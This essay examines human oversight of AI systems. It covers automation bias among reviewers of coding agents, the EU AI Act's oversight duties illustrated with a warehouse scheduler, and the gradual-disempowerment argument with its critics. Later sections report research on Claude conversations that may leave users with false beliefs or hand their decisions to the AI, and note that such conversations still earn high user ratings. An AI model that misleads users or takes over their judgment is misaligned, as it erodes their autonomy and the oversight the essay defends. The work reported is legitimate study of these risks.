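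Occasional practice may not protect the skills that supervision depends on. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study practised steering by hand, but their navigation skills declined. A programmer who practises on problems that Claude could easily solve will maintain her ability to write code, but Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging. She might do better to debug some of the agent's broken code without asking the agent for help.

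Examples of whole teams cutting back are much harder to find. Companies that changed how they supervise agents have tended to remove approvals. The payroll company Gusto, for instance, adopted auto mode because engineers were so tired of permission requests that they were bypassing the checks entirely.

Mitchell and colleagues would like employers to do more. They propose that people regularly do their underlying work without AI, take breaks, and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. Employers should also stop rewarding sheer volume of output and prevent people from giving approvals they benefit from. Software makers could group related changes for review, or have users record their own view before seeing the agent's. This last measure would probably have helped Owen. If he had written down how cancellation should work before seeing the plan, he might have thought of the accountant,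 or at least noticed that the plan did something he hadn't mentioned.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. This would measure attention directly, but they acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge reviewers' performance.

Much of this draws on research in other fields, so it is unclear how well it would work with coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and needs someone to authorise them. The reply is fair, but programmers seem to have adapted somewhat, since they turn down plans 13 times as often as single commands.

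Getting people to accept the proposals may be harder than designing them. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users like systems less when those systems reduce overreliance. An employer that asked its programmers to work without AI for a day each month would also face the reluctance that METR encountered, and less work would get done that day.

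## The European Union's duty to guard against automation bias

Most of the measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose would take up employers' time, so few employers are likely to adopt them voluntarily. The European Union (EU) has made human oversight of some AI systems a legal duty. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it explicitly mentions automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU law to name any cognitive bias.

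Naming automation bias is useful only if people who know about it can counteract it. The duty doesn't apply until December 2027, so the law has no results to check yet, but psychologists have tested similar measures for decades.

### What overseers must be able to do

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device, or because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, managing workers, education and law enforcement. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

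Suppose Marta manages a warehouse in Lyon. Software ranks her workers for each shift by their punctuality and by how often they accept the shifts it offers, and she approves the rota. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists a scheduler much like this one as high-risk. Under Article 14, whose amended text appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must therefore reach her employer in a form that enables her to:

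- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies;
- "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output in any particular case;
- stop it safely.

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The EU or its member states can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

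### Who is responsible for the bias

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, Marta's employer, as the deployer, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if it has reason to think using it as instructed is dangerous. It must also tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the software.

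Neither article places a duty on Marta herself. She must be able to overrule the rota, but she could approve every rota for a year without breaching either article.

The clause on automation bias applies to the provider, which Laux and Ruschemeier think is a poor match for the causes of the bias. The provider controls the screen Marta looks at and its instructions, but her employer, the deployer, controls how many rotas she has to approve, how tired she is while approving them, and what happens to her if one goes wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read the deployer's duties as covering the bias too, but this isn't explicit in the text.

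They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to give notice. A provider could then comply by putting a line at the top of Marta's screen saying that people tend to trust software too much. They think the law should require measures that make the bias less likely, because Article 14 calls for effective oversight.

### Whether shift software is high-risk

Annex III covers systems that decide the terms of people's work, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or monitor performance. In the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), "decisions" include those that a person formally takes while relying significantly on the AI's output, so an employer can't escape the law by having Marta click "approve". This test is closer to real authority than to formal authority.

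The Commission's examples draw the line as follows:

| What the software does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranks workers for shifts by punctuality, ratings and refused shifts | Yes |
| Shares out a law firm's cases by lawyers' billing hours and speed of reply | Yes |
| Allocates tasks by the availability that workers have entered | No |
| Gives a delivery to a courier who is nearby | Generally no |
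| Suggests busy areas to couriers, who can ignore it without penalty | No |
| Books job interviews when both sides are free | No, exempt as a narrow procedural task |

Forecast-driven schedules like the one that disrupted Jannette Navarro's childcare are harder to classify. Software that used only customer forecasts and workers' stated availability would not allocate tasks by behaviour. But the Commission also counts working time and rest periods among the terms of work, and gives a significant change to regular hours as an example of a decision that affects those terms. Moving a lunch break within a shift is too minor to count. A scheduler that keeps cancelling shifts at short notice could plausibly be classified either way. Fair-workweek laws avoid this question because they regulate notice and pay regardless of how the schedule was produced.

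The guidelines won't settle such cases conclusively. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, they won't be binding even when final, and the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting them.

Article 14 would not help most of the people in the earlier cases. Ines's calendar assistant is similar to the interview scheduler but is not used for hiring, and drafting comics or ordinary code is not on the list. These uses are left out because the article is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It therefore protects Marta's authority only as a means of protecting other people.

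### The postponement

The rules for high-risk uses such as employment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days before that and moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The delay happened partly because technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that providers who follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

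Providers therefore have little official guidance on how to make overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias.

### Green's objection

Some critics think oversight duties can make things worse. Ben Green examined rules for government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found two flaws. First, the vast majority of the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight the rules call for. Second, if everybody still assumes that a person will catch the errors, governments feel safer adopting the algorithm, and the officials and vendors responsible for it face less blame when it does harm.

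For example, suppose a city wants to use software that flags benefit claims as fraudulent, and critics point out that it flags many honest people. Officials reply that a caseworker will review every flag. If the caseworkers agree with nearly all of them, the review protects hardly anyone, but officials have answered the critics and can blame the caseworkers for mistakes. Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it, including with evidence about whether people can oversee it, and to submit that justification to democratic review.

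A defender of the AI Act can reply that a legal duty strengthens the overseer's position. When Marta overrides the rota and her boss complains, she can point out that the law requires her to have the authority to do it. She is also entitled to training and support, and the provider has to enable her to understand the system's limits. The argument is weaker on time, because the Act doesn't mention it. Marta could say that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the rota, but Article 26 also leaves her employer free to organise its own resources.

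The strength of this reply depends on why overseers fail. Amazon's warehouse managers already disagreed with their software, so a legal right to override it would help people like them if the law covered their case. The Greenfields analysts had full permission to override the agent but went along with it because its suggestions seemed sensible. A right to refuse doesn't help someone who sees no reason to use it, and Green's objection is mainly about such people. The awareness clause is the part of Article 14 meant to help them.

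### Warnings, training and accountability

The evidence on simple warnings is discouraging. Skitka's students and the pilots who shut down a healthy engine had all been warned beforehand, yet most of the time they followed the machine's bad advice. Neither experiment had an unwarned group for comparison, so the warnings may have helped somewhat, but they clearly didn't solve the problem. Both warnings were also more specific than a general notice about automation bias.

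Training can do more, though for Skitka's students it reduced only commission errors. This makes sense if knowing about the bias prompts people to question the advice they get, because that wouldn't help them catch problems the system fails to flag.

In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors worked through six written cases with a chatbot's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose recommendations were all sound. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether it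 helped, but doctors could still be misled after 20 hours of training, which is far more than most overseers are likely to get.

Holding people responsible for results looks more promising. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Payment and immediate feedback had a similar effect on people solving puzzles in Shaw and Nave's research.

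Accountability and payment can work even if nobody knows what automation bias is. Laux and Ruschemeier make the same point about workload, which an employer could reduce without making anyone more self-aware. They think the Act is unnecessarily limited because it asks only for awareness. On this evidence they seem right, since some of the better measures change people's behavior without affecting their beliefs about themselves.

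### Explanations

Article 14 also calls for overseers to interpret the AI's output, and many developers hoped that explanations would help people spot its mistakes. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, describe the results as mixed. Explanations can persuade people to accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct, as Bansal and colleagues found in a 2021 experiment.

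In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had a total of 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check than the maze was to solve. A line drawn through a complicated maze does this, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

Marta's scheduler could show that it ranked a worker low because he had been late four times, and she could check that against the time clock. A statement like "he is 78% likely to be unreliable" would be much harder for her to check, and may do little except make the ranking sound well founded.

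### Making people answer first

Another approach is to change when people see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. In one design, people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise their choice. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, and in the third, they had to wait for it.

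The experiment had 199 participants and compared these designs with two ordinary ones that showed the AI's suggestion straight away, with an explanation or a statement of its confidence. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, meaning that people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, though they still accepted some.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The market may therefore fail to supply good oversight tools, because a vendor that asks customers which version they prefer will probably be steered towards the one that makes them think least. Marta might also dislike such a design if she had to enter her own ranking of 40 workers every Monday and then found that the software's was nearly identical.

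People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the forcing designs than people who don't. An employer could therefore choose overseers who enjoy it, although Article 26 covers competence and training but not temperament.

Answering first has a further limit, according to Holmberg and colleagues. The person still receives a finished recommendation that she had no part in producing, and has to reason backwards to work out where it came from. They discuss alternatives that leave more of the analysis to the person. One presents evidence for and against several options without recommending any, and another only asks questions about the person's reasoning. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test these designs. They accept that heavy automation may be fine where little is at stake or time is short.

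Adding effort at the wrong moment can backfire. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Beck and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. So if Marta's employer asks her to justify every override in writing but lets her approve a rota with one click, she will probably override the software less often. Requiring her to write a sentence about her own view before she sees the software's would take similar effort without making it harder to disagree than to agree.

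In the same experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did, with sceptical people catching more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the experiment to illustrate automation bias. It concludes that people over-rely on AI in some contexts, and that AI's effects on autonomy vary with the user and the type of use. This conclusion gives little support to using the same warning for every high-risk system.

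Making overseers more sceptical can also do harm. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a law concerned with only one bias may encourage providers to push people too far the other way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 of the scheduler's 100 assignments are fair. If Marta is deferential, she corrects one of the five unfair ones and leaves the rest alone, so four workers are treated unfairly. If she is suspicious, she corrects all five but also replaces ten fair assignments with worse ones. She exercises far more authority in the second case, but ten workers have a complaint instead of four.

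### Proving that somebody deferred

Regulators will also need to tell whether a provider or employer has met the duty, which is difficult because awareness is a state of mind. A single decision rarely shows bias, because an unbiased person might have made it too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what information overseers received and when they made decisions. Some evidence would be clear without a psychologist, such as a log showing that Marta approved 200 assignments in five minutes, an average of a second and a half on each.

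More careful deference is harder to detect, particularly when people disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. But picking one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a recruiter who considered the result fair might have been using their own judgment or just deferring to the system.

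They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement directly might give the best evidence, though they doubt that legislators would require such expensive tests for every system. Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command was a test of this kind, and nobody had to establish what the testers were aware of.

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can be such a decision if a lender's final choice depends decisively on it, even if an employee can choose otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules, with fully informed overseers, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

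### The people decided about

Marta's workers, like the credit applicant in that case, have no control over the software involved. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight usually centres on the wrong person. Researchers examine whether the judge, doctor or recruiter exercises sound judgment with AI support. Ji thinks they should also examine whether the people affected can still understand, question and reshape the decisions.

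Suppose Samir, who works in Marta's warehouse, turns down evening shifts because he looks after his mother. The software lowers his ranking, so he gets fewer shifts and none of the important ones. After a year he has little experience to show and doesn't apply to become a team leader. Marta may have reviewed every rota carefully and found each one reasonable. Samir chose only to keep his evenings free, but the software's ranking made that choice affect his career. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's word "drifting" for entering a future through inertia or procedural momentum, without confronting it as a decision.

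The AI Act requires Samir's employer to tell him that it uses the system, and Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. But Samir would have to ask about a particular decision, and no single rota caused the harm.

Ji argues philosophically and does not test whether affected people would do better than overseers. Focusing on operators is also practical, since Marta can change the rota before Samir loses the shift. But the parents in Boston and the baristas in Seattle had to live with the results, so they noticed problems that the people running the software had missed or tolerated. Workers like Samir could do the same if they could see the pattern. Samir would learn more from a monthly record of how many shifts each worker received and what had lowered his own ranking than from a notice that the software exists.

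## The argument that whole societies could lose control gradually

Samir has some leverage over the warehouse because it can't run without people. If enough of his colleagues walked out over their shifts, the orders would stop. He also has a little leverage over his government, which needs his vote and the tax on his wages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could gradually take this leverage away from nearly everyone, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They define disempowerment as people losing any meaningful ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and they think it could become permanent.

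### The premises and the conclusion

Their six core claims condense into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's labour and participation.
2. AI can replace that labour and participation, which removes the need.
3. Competition rewards those who hand more over to AI and penalises those who hold back.
4. The same process weakens the means people would use to resist.
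5. So people could permanently lose influence over the systems they depend on, without anyone having planned it.

People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but much of their influence comes from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they want to earn money, and other people can buy it because they earn money too, so coffee drinkers' wishes matter without anyone having to decide that they should. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, pay for labour made up around 60% of US GDP and consumer spending around 70%. They think the influence that comes from being needed is hard to recognise because nobody has seen an economy without it.

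Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex work. AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the work they would otherwise move to.

Companies would then have several reasons to hand over more. They can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, but a human expert takes years to train. Employing a person also brings taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, few of which apply to software. Expecting automation can also speed it up. A student who thinks AI will soon do most packaging design may not spend four years learning it, and companies may not train her. Fewer people can then do the job, which makes the AI more attractive. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, who lost their skills after the machine arrived, people in this case would never acquire them.

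The fourth premise is about how economies, states and cultures affect one another. Workers who lose bargaining power might ask the state to protect them. But companies that profit from replacing people could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

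In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep getting richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks, and the growth may hide the shift. A whole society would be in much the same position as Ines. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

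### A studio that gives way knowingly

Suppose the studio where Ines works designs packaging, and its owner, Petra, wants her designers to choose every layout and agree on their own hours. A job takes her studio three weeks and costs €20,000. Two rival studios let AI agents schedule staff and develop designs, and deliver in four days for €6,000.

Petra knows what she would be giving up, so she holds out for a year and loses a third of her clients. Then she buys the same agents but requires a designer to approve each layout. A rival drops its approvals and can work faster than her studio, so six months later she drops hers too. Her designers object. Two years earlier, their resigning together would have stopped all work at the studio, but now it would save her money.

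The outcome across the industry could be similar even if Petra never gave way. Suppose studios that keep people in charge start with 90% of the market and grow by 5% a year, while the others grow by 15%. After $t$ years, the ratio of the first group's sales to the second's is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\left(\frac{1.05}{1.15}\right)^{t}$$

The market share of studios that keep people in charge falls from 90% to 78% after ten years, about half after 24, and 19% after 40. No studio changes its policy in that time, and everybody may see the decline happening. The result depends entirely on the invented growth rates. If enough clients paid extra for human decisions, or a law required them at every studio, the gap in growth could close, and the share would then stay at 90%.

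### Reasons to doubt it

Davidson (2025) raises several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes. Mainly, he thinks a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies and have strong selfish reasons to keep that control. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Their AI systems, if truthful, could warn them that they were heading for disaster. Davidson can't see why such people would compete so hard that they all lost.

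Davidson also doubts that people would lose their economic power to AI. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own the capital. If AI systems do earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the money. On this view, people would still hold wealth and power, though it might be very few people. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, provided that developers have solved alignment. Roughly, an aligned AI system reliably pursues what the people it serves want.

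Another objection is that handing over decisions can be good. Davidson thinks aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than human leaders, and that refusing to hand over control to it could be a grave mistake. He compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. As with Ines's declined invitations, people who care mainly about results disagree with people who care about control. But Ines can take her calendar back, while a society that hands over control permanently has to be right about the AI's alignment the first time. That is a reason to keep the arrangement reversible even if the AI seems excellent.

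Finally, Davidson suggests leaving most of the work on gradual loss of control until later. An AI takeover or a coup might succeed before anyone could respond, but a gradual loss would give people time to understand what was happening and use AI to help fix it.

### Moving the burden from one institution to another

Kulveit complains that critics keep shifting the problem from one institution to another. When he argues that workers will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. When he asks why a state that no longer needs workers would do that, they answer that democratic culture will make it. When he argues that AI will increasingly shape culture, they point back to the economy or the government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but people's declining usefulness weakens all three institutions together, so none can be relied on to make up for the weakness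 of the others.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes the state will stay sound while everything around it changes. Davidson's argument about taxing AI wages is vulnerable to it, since somebody has to make the government collect the tax and pay it out. But the reply doesn't show that the institutions will fail together. The institutions start out serving people fairly well, and because they influence each other, they can also keep each other in order. A government that still answers to voters could protect their incomes, which would help them keep their influence. To decide between these possibilities, we would need to know which institutions weaken first and how fast, and nobody has measured that.

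Davidson's point about owners and leaders is a better objection to the claim that everyone will lose power, but it is much less reassuring for people who are neither. If a few hundred people own the agents that run Petra's industry, her designers have still lost their say.

Leaders may also lose control, since formal authority can outlast real authority by centuries. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide what it collects. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that kings with absolute power became figureheads, and that English aristocrats could see the Industrial Revolution happening but still missed out on most of the new wealth.

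The kings don't fit gradual loss well, though. Charles I noticed that Parliament was challenging his authority, fought a war over it, and was executed. The aristocrats fit better, because they lost their dominance to people who had found a new way to get rich, and noticing the change didn't help them much.

Davidson also gives the best reply to his own point about truthful AI. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, and companies may stop selling AI that delivers bad news, particularly about the companies themselves. Governments may want systems that justify their policies. A minority would still use truthful AI, but everyone else could treat its warnings as a political attack. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts it because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and because employees of AI companies would want honest systems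 for their own use.

### Which premises need people not to notice

The first two premises would hold no matter how closely people watched. Whether a warehouse needs workers doesn't depend on what the workers know. People may not appreciate how much they gain from being needed, but that affects how they respond, not whether the premise is true.

Competitive pressure also affects people who understand it. Petra understood her situation well, and better information would not have brought her clients back. She had no way to hold her rivals to the same rule.

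Noticing matters most for the fourth premise, because people can resist effectively only for a limited time. Workers can strike effectively while their employer needs them, and voters can demand a law while politicians need their votes. Seattle's shop workers used both kinds of leverage to get advance notice of their shifts. People need to notice the loss while they still have enough leverage to win rules that bind everyone at once. Otherwise, they may understand their position but be unable to change it. Davidson's advice to wait therefore relies on the problem becoming obvious before the leverage is gone. Relative disempowerment is the version least likely to become obvious in time, because most people's lives would be improving.

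Even if people noticed in time, they would still have to agree on what to do. Davidson, trying to strengthen the thesis, lists some obstacles: hundreds of people might have to agree, rivals might hate each other too much to make a deal, and one country might be unable to check that another country's AI would honour it. These obstacles are serious, but countries and companies have reached agreements despite such obstacles before. The claim that all people will lose control permanently seems the weakest part of the argument, because it requires them to keep failing to agree for as long as agreement could help. It is easier to believe that most people could lose much of their influence while seeing it happen.

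### What users thought of conversations that could mislead them

If people dislike AI that undermines their judgment, companies will have a commercial reason to sell truthful AI. Ratings of conversations with Claude provide some evidence on whether they do.

For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A Claude model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". The user might form false beliefs from the conversation, hand moral judgments to the AI, or let it make decisions or write messages that should reflect the user's own values.

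Anthropic reports that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to give users false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to lead them to hand over moral judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to lead them to hand over actions. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

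The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone was handing over more each month.

The low rates are also weak evidence about scheduling. The scale for actions rates help with low-stakes or technical tasks as having no disempowerment potential, so each of Ines's bookings would probably have scored "none". Sharma and colleagues also don't count losing a skill as disempowering unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on her values. These choices make sense for finding conversations that someone might regret, but a person could hand over her whole calendar, one harmless decision at a time, without appearing in the figures.

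The researchers measured user approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. The share fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the AI's moral judgments or sent its messages. Some of these users wrote things like "it wasn't me" about messages that Claude had drafted and they had sent.

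Nobody rated the same conversation twice, so the ratings don't establish that people enjoy such conversations at first and regret them later, though that may be true. The researchers also identified many of the acted-on cases from expressions of regret, so the low ratings for those cases partly result from that selection.

The ratings of conversations involving false beliefs are more worrying. People who had adopted such beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated their conversations above average, so they can't have found the AI's influence very uncomfortable. Most of them continued to express the beliefs. A truthful assistant would have had to tell these users something they did not want to hear.

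Developers often train AI models on people's ratings of replies, which could teach the models to undermine users' judgment. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program used in training to predict which replies people will like. It scored replies to 360 invented prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's decisions. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't reduce the share of disempowering ones or raise it much. The test gives only weak support to the fear that market pressure will produce flattering AI. It also suggests that training on general helpfulness and honesty won't solve the problem by itself.

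Between late 2024 and late 2025, disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations. The researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, for example, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Mathematicians who noticed together

Many of those Claude users seem not to have noticed its influence on them, but mathematicians quickly noticed what AI was doing to their profession. In June 2026, a group of them published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Universiteit Leiden (2026) described the wider question it raises as how to "maintain control, reliability, and recognition" as technology changes. On 11 September, soon after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems, 25 Fields Medal winners issued their own declaration.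 Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, wrote that it reflected many mathematicians' growing alarm.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) published, the medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many areas of mathematics. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a way of measuring understanding, because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies can now announce solutions so fast, they say, that nobody has time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. The medallists fear losing the "human transmission chain" that passes ideas from one mathematician to another, and expect other scientific and creative professions to face similar trouble.

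Their complaint resembles that of the comic artist who wondered whether an author was needed at all, but more than 7,000 people had signed theirs within about a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Like the parents in Boston, they were reacting to something sudden and public. They were also unusually well placed to judge it, because they knew how long people had failed to solve these problems.

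The mathematician Ben Green (not the critic of oversight rules) thinks this gives his colleagues a duty to speak up. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) writes that mathematicians can see how fast AI is developing without relying on the companies' publicity. He was introducing a letter in which 42 mathematicians made this point to the president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. They are worried about existential risk generally rather than a gradual loss of influence, but their letter still supports Davidson's expectation that some people will see trouble coming and say so.

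Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind does not think mathematics is losing anything essential. In a response published by Proofs and Prompts, he agrees that understanding is what makes mathematics valuable but argues that ideas of understanding have always changed. For example, people classified the finite simple groups without AI, but the proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects that groups of mathematicians will likewise work together to interpret AI's results.

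The medallists have noticed what is happening, but that has not given them much control. They call for urgent action by mathematicians, companies and society, but also write that the outcome will depend largely on "the humans in control of this new technology", who are mostly people other than the medallists.

### Rules that bind everyone

Conference organisers have more direct power, because they decide which papers to accept. For example, a leading conference could let authors use AI but require each paper to include a video of one author explaining the work.

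Such a rule would address the competition that defeated Petra. An author who took a month to understand her proof wouldn't fall behind someone who had hoped to skip that step, because both would have to make the video. Petra would have had similar protection if all her clients had required a designer to explain each layout. However, authors could submit to other conferences, so the rule would protect understanding only while they valued a place at this one enough to accept the requirement.

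The video would also test whether someone understands the decisions better than it would show who made them. The Greenfields analysts gave good reasons for choices that a coin had largely settled. An author could likewise learn to explain a proof well after an AI had picked the problem, the method and the order of the argument. This may be acceptable in mathematics, where a proof is valid whoever chose it and the main aim is for somebody to understand it. A video would be less useful to a designer who wants to make the choices herself.

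Rules like this also need public support, and everyday choices suggest that many people are content to hand decisions over to AI. Respondents to Wheeler and colleagues' survey rarely asked explicitly to keep the final say, and many of the developers METR studied didn't want to work without AI.

But such choices are weak evidence of what people want for society. Petra could drop human approvals at her own studio while campaigning for a law that requires them for every design. If she kept the approvals, she might lose her clients and would do almost nothing to change how the industry works.
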